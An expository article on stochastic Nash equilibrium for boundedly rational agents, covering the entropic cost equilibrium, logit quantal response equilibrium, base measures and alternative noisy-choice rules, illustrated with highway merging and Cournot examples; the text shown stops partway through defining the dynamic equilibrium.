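# Stochastic Nash equilibrium for boundedly rational agents in continuous-state dynamic games

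## Dynamic games, Nash equilibrium and noisy choice

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. In a dynamic game, the participants (called players or agents) act repeatedly, and their actions change a shared state, such as the positions of cars on a road or the stock of fish in a lake, from one time step to the next. The usual prediction for such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of behaviours in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A stochastic Nash equilibrium for boundedly rational agents is a looser prediction, in which each player chooses randomly and makes worse choices less often than better ones, without reliably finding the best.

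In the robotics paper *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021) proposed a "stochastic Nash equilibrium for boundedly rational agents", which they named the entropic cost equilibrium. They wanted to infer what human drivers care about from recordings of their driving, and they doubted that people on a road ever reach an exact equilibrium. Their concept extends quantal response equilibrium to continuous states and actions. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in the 1990s to explain how people play games in the laboratory.

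### A merging car as a dynamic game

One of Mehr and colleagues' test cases is a highway on-ramp in China. They used 87 recorded merges, which took 6.3 seconds on average, in traffic moving at roughly 3 metres per second. Each recording has a merging car, a follower behind it on the main lane, and a leader ahead. The leader does not react to other cars, so they treated it as a moving obstacle and modelled only the merging car and the follower as players.

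In a stripped-down version, each car keeps to a fixed path and its driver controls only the speed. The *state* $s_t$ at time step $t$ is then a list of four numbers, the position and speed of each car. The *action* $a_t^i$ of driver $i$ is an acceleration. Both are continuous: a driver can brake at 1.37 metres per second squared, and need not pick from a menu of "brake", "coast" and "accelerate". The state moves according to

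$$s_{t+1} = f(t, s_t, a_t) + g(s_t)\,w_t ,$$

where $a_t$ collects both drivers' actions, $f$ is the physics, $w_t$ is a random disturbance such as a gust or a slippery patch, and $g$ sets how strongly the disturbance acts in each state. With steps of a tenth of a second, a follower travelling at 3 metres per second who brakes at 1 metre per second squared slows to 2.9 by the next step, give or take the disturbance.

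At each step driver $i$ pays a cost $c^i(s_t, a_t)$. For the on-ramp, Mehr and colleagues built the costs from nine features, among them progress along the road, large accelerations, speed relative to the other cars, and a penalty that rises as two cars come close. The closeness penalty is what makes this a game, since neither driver controls the gap alone. Over $T$ steps the driver's expected *cumulative cost* is

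$$J^i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T} c^i(s_t, a_t).$$

In a game with no last step, a discount factor $\beta$ below 1 multiplies a cost $k$ steps ahead by $\beta^k$, which keeps the total cost finite when the costs are bounded.

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the players' *policies*. A policy $\pi_t^i(a \mid s)$ gives, for each state and time, a probability distribution over a player's actions. The follower's policy might put most of the probability on gentle braking when the merging car is half a length ahead, and on holding speed when the merging car has fallen behind. If a driver always does the same thing in the same state, their policy puts all the probability on one action. Given the state, the two drivers draw their actions independently, because neither sees the other's action before choosing their own.

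### What players do at a Nash equilibrium

Write $V_t^i(s;\pi)$ for the cost player $i$ expects from time $t$ to the end, starting in state $s$, when everyone follows $\pi$. A set of policies $\pi^*$ is a *feedback Nash equilibrium* if

$$V_t^i(s;\,\pi^{i*},\pi^{-i*}) \;\le\; V_t^i(s;\,\pi^{i},\pi^{-i*})$$

for every player $i$, every time $t$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi^i$, where $-i$ means "everyone except $i$". In words, no driver can lower their own expected cost by deviating alone, wherever the cars happen to be and however much of the merge remains.

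The words "every state" distinguish this from an open-loop equilibrium, in which each player commits at the start to a fixed sequence of actions. Domínguez Corella and Hernández-Lerma (2019), in *The maximum principle for discrete-time control systems and applications to dynamic games*, call such a sequence a plan. A driver following a plan keeps accelerating on schedule even if the other car has unexpectedly stopped. *A cartel-fringe model in a nonrenewable resource economy with many fringe firms* (2025) notes that economists often criticise open-loop equilibria as unrealistic for this reason, though in the resource market it studies, both kinds of equilibrium lead to the same extraction path. With gusts and human error on the road, the two generally differ, and a model of merging needs feedback.

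In good cases, feedback equilibria can be computed by working backward from the last step. At that step the drivers face an ordinary one-shot game with costs $c^i(s_T, \cdot)$, and solving it for each possible state gives the cost $V_T^i$ of arriving there. One step earlier they face another one-shot game, in which an action costs $c^i$ now plus the *continuation cost*, the expected value of $V_T^i$ at the state it leads to. Repeating this calculation for each earlier step solves the whole game. *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria* (2021) defines feedback policies through a static game at each state and stage, and *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) describes the whole game as a sequence of nested equilibrium problems.

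Players in these one-shot games meet two demanding conditions. First, they minimise expected cost exactly, so if braking at 1.0 has a lower expected cost than braking at 1.1, even by a thousandth of a unit, they never brake at 1.1. Second, their beliefs are correct, meaning that each driver computes expected costs from the policy the other driver actually follows. They may still be unable to predict the other driver's action, because the policy can be random.

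The noisy equilibrium concepts drop exact minimisation but keep correct beliefs. The follower sometimes brakes too hard, and the merging driver knows how often and by how much, and allows for this in their own noisy choice. Mehr and colleagues justify dropping exact minimisation by citing people's limited information, computing ability and time, and the fact that actions can differ from what the person intended. These are good reasons, but most of them also count against correct beliefs. A driver who has two seconds to check a side mirror and decide is no better able to know the distribution of a stranger's pedal errors than to find the exact optimum. The best defence of correct beliefs is experience, since most drivers have merged hundreds of times and have a fair idea of what others do. This defence is much weaker for a game that people play only once.

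### Three sources of randomness

Randomness enters a dynamic game in three places, and the word "stochastic" could refer to any of them.

*Disturbances* act on the state. For example, the follower presses the brake as intended, but the car slows a little less than expected because the road is wet. Perfectly rational players face disturbances too, and respond by minimising an expected cost.

*Deliberate mixing* happens when a player at a Nash equilibrium randomises between actions that are equally good. Suppose that at the end of the ramp each driver must either go or yield, with these costs (merging driver first, follower second):

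| | Follower goes | Follower yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging driver goes** | 10, 10 | 0, 1 |
| **Merging driver yields** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver always goes and the other always yields, and a third in which both choose at random. If the other driver goes with probability $p$, the expected cost of going is $10p$ and that of yielding is $p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p$. The two are equal at $p = 2/11$, about 18%, where each is about 1.82. When both drivers go with this probability, neither can change their own expected cost by switching strategy alone. Li, Feng and colleagues (2023) recall in *Noise-induced stochastic Nash equilibrium* that, in the matrix games of evolutionary theory, a Nash equilibrium that uses every available strategy is never strict, meaning that it never does strictly better against itself than every alternative does against it.

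*Noisy choice* is randomising among actions that are not equally good. In the same table, suppose each driver's odds of choosing an action fall by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) for every extra unit of expected cost. If both drivers have correct beliefs about each other, the symmetric solution has each going about 27% of the time. Going then costs about 2.7 and yielding about 1.7, so each driver would do better to yield every time. The entropic cost equilibrium adds this last kind of randomness, and disturbances may also be present.

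The three are harder to tell apart in data than to define. If an observer could watch the pedals many times in the same state, a disturbance would appear as variation in where the car ends up after the same press. Mixing and noisy choice would both appear as variation in the press itself, and the observer could separate them only by knowing the drivers' costs. With only a recording of positions, the observer would also struggle to tell a disturbance from the other two, because an odd movement of the car could come from the road or from the driver's press.

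### Entropy, KL divergence and temperature

Three quantities measure how noisy a choice is.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a density $p$ over actions it is

$$\mathcal{H}(p) = -\int p(a)\,\log p(a)\,da ,$$

with a sum in place of the integral when there is a finite list of actions. Using natural logarithms, a fair coin has entropy $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has entropy 0.33. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, entropy is $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, so accelerations with a spread of 0.5 metres per second squared have entropy 0.73.

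For continuous actions, the entropy can be negative. For example, cutting the spread to 0.1 gives −0.88. The entropy also depends on the units. Measuring the same accelerations in kilometres per hour per second raises it by $\log 3.6 \approx 1.28$.

*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) avoids the problem by comparing one distribution with another:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\,da .$$

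The divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal, and it does not depend on units, because a change of units cancels in the ratio. The divergence of the 90% coin from a fair one is 0.37, while that of the fair coin from the 90% coin is 0.51, so the order matters. When $q$ is uniform on an interval of length $L$ and $p$ is supported on that interval, $D(p\,\|\,q) = \log L - \mathcal{H}(p)$, so higher entropy means $p$ is closer to uniform. A noisy-choice model can use a different $q$. The $q$ it uses is its *base measure*, the distribution a player follows when all actions have the same cost.

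*Temperature*, written $\tau$, is the amount of noise in choice. If $\bar Q(a)$ is the expected cost of action $a$, the rule behind the entropic cost equilibrium is

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar Q(a)}{\tau}\right).$$

If the costs of two actions differ by half a unit, a player picks the worse one 0.7% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$, 38% at $\tau = 1$ and 49% at $\tau = 10$. For a continuous action, if the cost of braking rises as $2(a - a^*)^2$ on either side of the best acceleration $a^*$, the rule gives a normal distribution centred on $a^*$ with standard deviation $\sqrt{\tau}/2$. This is 0.5 m/s² at $\tau = 1$ and 0.05 m/s² at $\tau = 0.01$.

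Mehr and colleagues give each player a separate temperature. Play returns to a Nash equilibrium as all the temperatures go to zero, and choice becomes uniform as they grow without limit. The uniform limit requires a bounded set of actions, because no uniform distribution exists over all real numbers, and on an unbounded set the bell curve keeps widening. In their calculations they fix every temperature at 1. This is less restrictive than it looks, because temperature has meaning only relative to the units in which costs are measured. Doubling both a player's temperature and all of that player's costs leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

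### Other meanings of "stochastic Nash equilibrium"

A search for "stochastic Nash equilibrium" turns up mostly work in optimisation on games whose payoffs are expectations over uncertain data, rather than work on boundedly rational agents. Xu and Zhang (2008), in *Stochastic Nash Equilibrium Problems*, look for decisions $x_1^*, x_2^*, \ldots$ such that each $x_i^*$ minimises $\mathbb{E}[v_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*, \xi)]$, where $\xi$ is a random vector. They note that the idea was not new and cite earlier models of transport, wireless networks and electricity markets. Franci and Grammatico (2021), in *Forward–Backward algorithms for stochastic Nash equilibrium seeking*, give the example of energy companies that must decide before they know demand. *Finite-sample guarantees for data-driven forward-backward operator methods* (2025) still uses the term this way, for owners of electric cars who schedule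 tomorrow's charging at an uncertain price.

The players in all of these problems minimise exactly. The randomness is in the data, and the difficulty is to estimate an expectation from a limited sample. In this sense of the term, a merging game between two perfectly rational drivers has a stochastic Nash equilibrium if the wind is random. *Variational Inequality Approach to Stochastic Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2014), also within optimisation, uses a variant in which the equilibrium is a random vector that must be a Nash equilibrium for almost every realisation of the data, as if the firms saw demand before choosing.

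Evolutionary biologists use "stochastic Nash equilibrium" in yet another sense. Li and colleagues consider a population whose payoffs fluctuate from one generation to the next, and define the equilibrium as a strategy that is a best reply to itself by *geometric* mean payoff. Growth multiplies over generations, so low payoffs matter more than they would in an ordinary average. A strategy that yields 1 or 4 with equal chance has an arithmetic mean of 2.5 but a geometric mean of 2, so a steady 2.2 beats it in the long run.

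This changes which equilibria exist. In their example, a safe strategy always pays about $a$, while a risky one pays about $b > a$ with probability $p$ against another risky player, and almost nothing otherwise. With $a = 4$, $b = 10$ and $p = 0.9$, their formula gives two mixed strategies, playing safe 50% or 20% of the time, each of which does strictly better against itself than any alternative does. No mixed strategy can do that under ordinary Nash equilibrium. The biological concept is still in use, and Li, Zhang and Tao review it in *Evolutionary Stability in Stochastic Environments*. Its noise comes from the environment, and the animals need not make errors.

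## Choosing the rule for noisy choice when actions are continuous

A noisy equilibrium needs a rule that turns expected payoffs into choice probabilities. The rule is easiest to study in a one-shot game, where everyone acts once and no state carries over. Economists usually write such games in terms of payoffs, which players maximise. A payoff is the negative of a cost, so the exponential rule from the merging example gives actions with higher expected payoffs more probability.

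### Quantal response equilibrium and its logit form

Suppose each player has a finite list of actions. Write $\bar u_i(a;p_{-i})$ for the payoff player $i$ expects from action $a$ when the others randomise with probabilities $p_{-i}$. A *quantal response function* $\sigma_i$ turns the list of expected payoffs into a probability for each action. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a fixed point of these functions:

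$$p_i = \sigma_i\big(\bar u_i(\cdot\,;p_{-i})\big)\quad\text{for every player } i.$$

Each player responds noisily to the others' actual probabilities, so beliefs are correct. If $\sigma_i$ put all the probability on the best actions, the condition would define a Nash equilibrium. The most common choice of $\sigma_i$ is the logit rule,

$$p_i(a) = \frac{e^{\bar u_i(a;p_{-i})/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\bar u_i(a';p_{-i})/\tau}} ,$$

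and its fixed points are *logit equilibria*. The solution of the merging table in which each driver goes 27% of the time is a logit equilibrium with $\tau=1$. Many economists write the rule with a precision $\lambda = 1/\tau$. As the noise goes to zero, McKelvey and Palfrey found, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria, though not necessarily all of them.

For a continuous action, the sum becomes an integral and the probabilities become a density. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004), in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, write it for actions between a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $H$:

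$$p_i(a) = \frac{e^{\bar u_i(a;p_{-i})/\tau}}{\int_{L}^{H} e^{\bar u_i(x;p_{-i})/\tau}\,dx}.$$

Perkins, Mertikopoulos and Leslie (2014), in *Game-theoretical control with continuous action sets*, use the same rule for engineering problems such as setting transmission power in wireless networks. They assume that each action set is a closed, bounded interval and that payoffs are bounded and continuous. The unknown in the fixed-point equation is now a function for each player, which usually has to be computed numerically, though a few games can be solved almost by hand.

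### Two firms choosing output

In a Cournot game, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Suppose two firms choose outputs $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, with no production costs and a price of $1-a-b$, which can be negative. The first firm earns $a(1-a-b)$. Its best reply to an average rival output of $m$ is $(1-m)/2$, so at the Nash equilibrium both firms produce 1/3 and each earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

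Under the logit rule, only the rival's mean output matters, because the rival's output enters the payoff linearly. Completing the square gives

$$p(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{a(1-m)-a^2}{\tau}\right) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(a-\tfrac{1-m}{2}\big)^2}{\tau}\right),\qquad 0\le a\le 1.$$

This is a normal distribution with variance $\tau/2$, centred on the best reply and cut off at 0 and 1. In a symmetric equilibrium its mean must equal $m$. Solving that one equation numerically gives:

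| Temperature $\tau$ | Standard deviation before the cut, $\sqrt{\tau/2}$ | Mean output in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | near 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.333 |
| 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.348 |
| 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.383 |
| very large | very large | 0.500 |

The bounds cause the whole shift in the mean. If outputs could be any real number, the bell curve would be symmetric about the best reply, so the equilibrium condition would be $m=(1-m)/2$ and the mean would stay at 1/3 at every temperature. At $\tau=0.18$, the bound at 0 removes 15% of the bell curve and the bound at 1 removes only 1%, which raises the mean. The most likely output falls to 0.309 because each firm's best reply is to produce less when its rival produces more.

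At $\tau = 0.18$, noise reduces each firm's average profit to 0.038, about a third of the Nash profit. Roughly 0.02 of the loss comes from higher average output and 0.05 from the spread of output around that average.

### Random payoff shocks

One derivation of the logit rule starts from a player who maximises exactly, but with a random shock added to each payoff. The player picks the action $k$ with the largest $u_k + \tau\varepsilon_k$, where the shocks $\varepsilon$ are independent draws from the Gumbel (or double exponential) distribution, for which the probability of a draw below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Suppose the shock to action $k$ is $x$. Action $k$ beats action $i$ if $\varepsilon_i$ is below $x+(u_k-u_i)/\tau$. Multiplying these probabilities together and averaging over $x$ gives

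$$P(k)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp\!\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_i e^{(u_i-u_k)/\tau}\Big)dx=\frac{1}{\sum_i e^{(u_i-u_k)/\tau}},$$

where the sum includes $i=k$. This is the logit rule.

Anderson and colleagues point out that the shocks have two interpretations. They may be mistakes in calculating or perceiving payoffs, which would make the player boundedly rational, or real preferences that an observer cannot see, which would make the player perfectly rational. Both interpretations give the same choice probabilities but lead to different conclusions about welfare. If the Cournot firms make mistakes, they lose two thirds of their profit. If their managers have unseen reasons for choosing odd output levels, a benefit that the payoff function leaves out offsets part of that loss.

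The weak point is the assumption that shocks follow a Gumbel distribution. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, observe that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for it. With two actions, the exact shape of the distribution may matter little. For example, reversing the skew of the Gumbel distribution leaves both choice probabilities unchanged. With more actions, this reversal does change the probabilities, and *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) shows that the gap widens as the number of alternatives grows, which is a concern when actions are continuous.

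The derivation of logit choice from independent Gumbel shocks also fails when actions are continuous. If every point of an interval had its own independent shock, the shocks would have no upper bound and no best action would exist. *Continuous Assortment Optimization with Logit Choice Probabilities under Incomplete Information* (2018), which models a shop choosing from a continuum of products, notes that the discrete argument does not carry over because it would require a maximum over uncountably many random variables.

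The repair is to let the player consider only a random scatter of actions. Dagsvik (1994), in *Discrete and Continuous Choice, Max-Stable Processes, and Independence from Irrelevant Attributes*, extended the theory of random payoffs to continuous choice sets, and *A Note on the Estimation of Job Amenities and Labor Productivity* (2023) sets out a version for workers choosing among firms. Each worker draws a random pool of prospects, and each prospect comes with its own shock. Applied to actions, the pool is a set of points $(a_k,\varepsilon_k)$ from a Poisson process, meaning that the numbers of points in separate regions are independent and their averages come from an intensity, here $q(a)\,da\;e^{-\varepsilon}d\varepsilon$. The expected number of prospects in a set of actions $B$ that are worth more than $z$ is

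$$e^{-z/\tau}\int_B q(a)\,e^{u(a)/\tau}\,da .$$

The probability that there are none is the exponential of minus this number, which has the Gumbel form again. The best prospect inside $B$ therefore competes with the best one outside it as two alternatives compete in the discrete case, and the player chooses from $B$ with probability

$$\frac{\int_B q(a)\,e^{u(a)/\tau}da}{\int q(a)\,e^{u(a)/\tau}da}.$$

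With $q=1$ this is the logit density. The function $q$ describes how often the agent considers each kind of action. It was absent from the discrete formula only because the agent considered every action exactly once.

### Effort to avoid mistakes

The same density results if the player knows which action is best but finds precision costly. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, model someone who must make an effort to avoid slips when carrying out a decision, and their derivation covers continuous actions directly. Let the player choose the whole distribution $p$ to maximise

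$$\int u(a)\,p(a)\,da-\tau D(p\,\|\,q),$$

where the KL divergence $D$ is the effort needed to move away from a default distribution $q$. Define $Z=\int q(a)e^{u(a)/\tau}da$ and $p^*(a)=q(a)e^{u(a)/\tau}/Z$. Substituting $p^*$ into the definition of the divergence shows that the objective equals

$$\tau\log Z-\tau D(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $p$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $p=p^*$. The best distribution is therefore the logit density weighted by $q$. When $q$ is uniform, the penalty term is temperature times entropy plus a constant, and Anderson and colleagues interpret the entropy term as a penalty for concentrating probability on high-payoff actions.

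In this derivation, the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly precision is penalized. If a player's distribution is a narrow bell curve and the default is uniform, halving the spread adds $\tau\log 2$, or about $0.69\tau$, to the penalty, however narrow the curve already is. The penalty for perfect accuracy would be infinite, so the player always leaves some error. This is believable for a driver pressing a brake pedal, but less so for a manager setting a price, since typing 50 takes no more effort than typing 49.

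### Costly information

Matějka and McKay instead suppose that the player can carry out any action perfectly but does not know the payoffs. The player starts with prior beliefs about them and can learn more at a cost, choosing both how much to learn and about what. The cost is a constant times the expected reduction in entropy. They motivate it by imagining a player who asks yes-or-no questions at a fixed price per question. With $\tau$ for the unit cost and $v_a$ for the true payoff of action $a$, the optimal choice probabilities are

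$$P(a\mid v)=\frac{P^0(a)\,e^{v_a/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}P^0(a')\,e^{v_{a'}/\tau}} .$$

Here $P^0(a)$ is the probability of choosing $a$, averaged over the player's prior beliefs. It weights actions as $q$ does, but it is determined as part of the solution, so an action that looks promising in advance gets a high weight. The rule reduces to plain logit when the actions are interchangeable in the player's prior beliefs.

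Optimal behaviour depends heavily on the assumed cost. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) replaces the entropy reduction with a family of costs built from a convex function, which leads to other forms of optimal behaviour. Some are related to familiar alternatives such as nested logit, a version of logit that groups similar options.

This derivation supports the continuous logit density least. In the Cournot example, each firm knows the demand curve and the distribution of its rival's output, so unless it can spy on the rival, it has nothing to investigate and would produce its best reply. Without spying, costly information produces noise only if the game includes some further uncertainty, such as about demand. Even then, the distribution of actions may not have a density. Matějka and Sims (2011), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*, proved that in a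 broad class of cases, an agent with a limited capacity for information does best to use only discrete actions, even though the payoffs and the initial uncertainty are continuous. Jung, Kim and colleagues later reached the same result in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems*. A firm with this limit might switch between three output levels and never produce anything in between.

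Anderson and colleagues add a route of their own that suits continuous actions better. Players keep adjusting an action in the direction that raises expected payoff, faster where the slope is steeper, and normally distributed errors disturb the adjustment:

$$da=\bar u'(a)\,dt+s\,dW .$$

Here $dW$ is a continuous stream of independent random shocks and $s$ is their size. The distribution of actions stops changing when it satisfies $p'(a)=\bar u'(a)\,p(a)/\tau$ with $\tau=s^2/2$, whose solution is the logit density. Players need to know only the local slope of their payoff. In the Cournot game the process settles down because the function $a+b-a^2-b^2-ab$ has the same slope in each firm's output as that firm's profit. The account fits experienced players whose behaviour has stabilised, but explains little about someone facing a decision for the first time.

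### Units, duplicated actions and the base measure

The logit density exists only if its normalising integral is finite. The integral is always finite when actions lie in a bounded interval and payoffs are bounded. When the action set is unbounded, the integral is infinite if the payoff is bounded below, for example because the player is indifferent between all actions or because a penalty levels off for extreme actions.

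In other cases the density exists only below a certain temperature. If the payoff is $-\log(1+|a|)$ and the action $a$ can be any real number, the density would be proportional to $(1+|a|)^{-1/\tau}$, which has a finite integral only when $\tau$ is below 1. Quadratic penalties grow fast enough to keep the integral finite at every temperature.

Even when actions are bounded, the logit prediction depends on how the modeller measures the action. Suppose a player is indifferent between all prices from 1 to 100. The logit density is uniform and the average price is 50.5. If the modeller treats the logarithm of the price as the action, the density is uniform in the logarithm and the average price is $99/\log 100$, about 21.5. The payoffs give no reason to prefer either measure. Changing from metres to feet doesn't affect the prediction, because it multiplies all lengths by the same constant, which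 cancels. The problem arises with nonlinear changes of scale, such as from price to log price or from a car's speed to its travel time.

In the Cournot game, a change of scale can even reverse the direction in which noise moves the mean. Suppose each firm is a farm that chooses the side $x$ of a square field and produces output $a=x^2$. The Nash equilibrium output is still 1/3 each. But if the logit density applies to $x$ between 0 and 1 rather than to $a$, with the same payoffs and the same temperature $\tau=0.18$, mean equilibrium output is about 0.295, which is below the Nash level, instead of 0.383, which is above it.

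Economists have known a discrete version of this problem since 1960, when Gérard Debreu criticised the logit rule for its treatment of duplicates. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. If a blue bus is added that is identical except for its colour, the logit rule gives each of the three a probability of one third. The chance of going by bus rises from a half to two thirds, even though the traveller has gained no real option.

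Choosing a scale for a continuous action also determines how many near-duplicates each option has. *Continuous Assortment Optimization* derives the continuous logit model as the limit of discrete models with more and more products, so the spacing of the discrete options still affects the choice probabilities in the limit. On a fine grid of prices from 1 to 100 with equal steps, about 9% of the points lie below 10. On a grid with equal percentage steps, half of them do. Because the logit rule gives each near-duplicate its own share of the probability, the second grid makes low prices more likely to be chosen.

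Debreu's objection does not apply to Matějka and McKay's model. A player who knows in advance that the two buses are equally fast ignores one of them, and the weights $P^0$ adjust so that the duplicate makes no difference. With continuous actions, though, the same adjustment can lead the player to use only a discrete set of actions, as Matějka and Sims found.

The practical remedy is to state the base measure openly and use

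$$p(a)=\frac{q(a)\,e^{\bar u(a)/\tau}}{\int q(x)\,e^{\bar u(x)/\tau}\,dx}.$$

If $q$ is a probability distribution and payoffs are bounded, the integral is finite even on an unbounded set. Switching from price to log price then makes no difference, provided that $q$ is converted too. The rule that Mehr and colleagues use for drivers has no $q$, which is equivalent to using a uniform $q$ in whatever units acceleration is measured.

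This makes the assumption explicit but does not determine it, and the choice affects the equilibrium. In the Cournot game with unbounded outputs, let $q$ be a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.3, representing the firms' habits. At $\tau=0.18$, each firm's mean output is halfway between its best reply and the mean of $q$. Lowering the mean of $q$ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces each firm's mean equilibrium output from 0.4 to 0.24.

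The best evidence for $q$ would be a record of what the same players do when little is at stake. Without one, the mechanism behind the noise can suggest a scale. For example, if errors come from how the foot presses a pedal, $q$ should probably be uniform in pedal pressure. The adjustment process of Anderson and colleagues uses the scale on which errors are the same size everywhere. Some methods for dynamic games use an earlier policy as $q$.

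### Why logit, and what could replace it

McKelvey and Palfrey's definition allows many other quantal response functions, such as the probit rule, which comes from normally distributed shocks. But Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in 2008 that if the shocks to different actions may have different distributions or depend on each other, QRE can fit any behaviour in any one-shot game and so makes no testable predictions.

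Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, give an example in which zero-mean shocks make a player usually choose the worse of two actions. The actions pay 1 and 2. The better action has no shock, and the worse one has a shock of 2 with probability 0.9 and of −18 otherwise, so the player picks the worse action 90% of the time. They reply to the criticism that applied work almost always assumes independent shocks with the same distribution, under which the worse of two actions never has a probability above one half. With $K$ actions, they report, such shocks can produce at most a fraction $1/K!$ of all conceivable predictions, or about 4% for four actions. An alternative is to restrict the response function itself. In a *regular* QRE, this function must be continuous, give every action some probability, give better actions more, and raise an action's probability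 when its own payoff rises.

Goeree and colleagues also describe a power rule, from the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which the probability of choosing an action is proportional to its expected payoff raised to a power. Doubling every payoff leaves this rule's predictions unchanged, whereas under the logit rule it has the same effect as halving the temperature. They use the power rule for a game in which the stakes double at every turn, where logit would make late choices implausibly precise. But the power rule needs positive payoffs, which the Cournot game does not guarantee. Adding a constant to every payoff also changes the power rule's predictions, but not those of the logit rule, which depends only on differences in payoff.

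Logit has a better justification than convenience. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) proves that Nash equilibrium, logit equilibrium and refinements of them are the only methods of prediction with two properties. First, players must be less likely to choose actions with lower expected payoffs. Second, when people play two unrelated games at once and add up the payoffs, the predictions for the pair must include playing the games independently, as predicted for each alone. The exponential appears because payoffs add across unrelated games while independent probabilities multiply, and an exponential turns sums into products. The theorem concerns finite games, so it does not settle which base measure to use when actions are continuous.

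Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, object to assuming that the shocks to different actions are independent. A shop that posts one price a day can learn how uncertain its profit is at each price, but not whether a good day for one price would also have been a good day for another, because it sees only the profit at the price it posted. In their equilibrium, each player considers all the joint distributions of shocks that fit what is known about each action, and optimistically believes the one with the highest expected value of the best shocked payoff. The player then chooses according to that belief.

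For example, suppose two actions have the same base payoff, and each receives a shock of +1 or −1 with equal probability. On average, the better action after the shocks is worth the base payoff if the shocks always agree, 0.5 more if they are independent, and 1 more if they are always opposite, which is what the optimist believes.

The concept contains Nash equilibrium and QRE as special cases. Some assumptions about the individual shocks give logit, while others give rules in which players never choose some actions. In simulations, the concept reproduces responses to cloned actions that logit equilibrium misses. If the modeller may choose any set of beliefs, it can fit anything, just like unrestricted QRE, but fixing the distribution of each action's shock makes it testable again. The optimism is harder to accept as psychology, and Gui and Taşkesen support it mainly by analogy with research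 on overconfidence and motivated beliefs.

The logit rule also treats players as indifferent to risk. The risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, which Eric Mazumdar and colleagues introduced, changes this, and Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, apply it to learning in games. In the version closest to logit, player $i$ chooses probabilities $p_i$ to minimise

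$$\frac1\theta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-\theta u_i(p_i,\,a_{-i})}\big]+\tau\sum_a p_i(a)\log p_i(a),$$

where the average is over the other players' actions, $u_i(p_i,a_{-i})$ is the player's payoff averaged over its own randomising, and $\theta$ measures aversion to risk. As $\theta$ goes to zero, the logit rule returns.

Suppose a safe action gives a payoff of 1 and a risky one gives 0 or 2 with equal probability, depending on what the other player does. An ordinary logit player chooses each action half the time. A risk-averse player with $\theta=\tau=1$ chooses the risky action only about 41% of the time.

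Gonzales and colleagues want such players for practical reasons. A small error in estimated payoffs can make a Nash equilibrium jump to very different behaviour, while their equilibrium changes smoothly. In their experiments, it is also more robust when agents meet partners they did not train with. These are good reasons to design software agents this way, but they are not evidence that people behave this way.

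Both of these newer concepts assume a finite list of actions. Extending them to continuous actions would again require choosing a base measure, for the entropy term in the risk-averse version and for the belief about shocks in the optimistic one. The logit density with a stated base measure therefore has the most complete theory for continuous actions such as accelerations and outputs.

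## Writing the equilibrium for a game played over time

In a one-shot game, the logit rule depends only on the expected cost of each action. In a dynamic game, an action also changes the state, so its expected cost includes later costs, which depend partly on the noise in the player's own later actions. A driver deciding whether to squeeze into a gap, for example, has to allow for how steadily they will steer once in it. Dynamic versions of the noisy equilibrium differ in how a player accounts for that later noise, and the choice of version can change the predictions a great deal.

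### The definition of the entropic cost equilibrium

Mehr and colleagues start from the cost of a *joint* action. If the game is in state $s$ at time $t$ and the players choose the actions $a=(a^1,\dots,a^N)$, player $i$ expects to pay

$$Q_t^i(s,a)=c^i(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}c^i(s_k,a_k)\,\Big|\,s_t=s,\;a_t=a\Big],$$

which is the cost now plus the expected cost of all later steps when everyone follows the policies $\pi$. At the last step only $c^i(s,a)$ remains.

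Player $i$ cannot see the others' choices before making its own, so it averages over what they might do:

$$\bar Q_t^i(s,a^i)=\mathbb{E}_{a^{-i}\sim\pi_t^{-i}(\cdot\mid s)}\,Q_t^i(s,a^i,a^{-i}).$$

A set of policies $\pi^*$ is an *entropic cost equilibrium* (ECE) if, for every player, time, state and action,

$$\pi_t^{i*}(a^i\mid s)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\bar Q_t^i(s,a^i)/\tau_i\big)}{\int\exp\!\big(-\bar Q_t^i(s,x)/\tau_i\big)\,dx},$$

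where $\bar Q_t^i$ is computed from $\pi^*$ itself.

If the last step of a merge is the go-or-yield standoff from the earlier table, the condition at that step reduces to the one-shot logit equilibrium, in which each driver goes 27% of the time at $\tau=1$.

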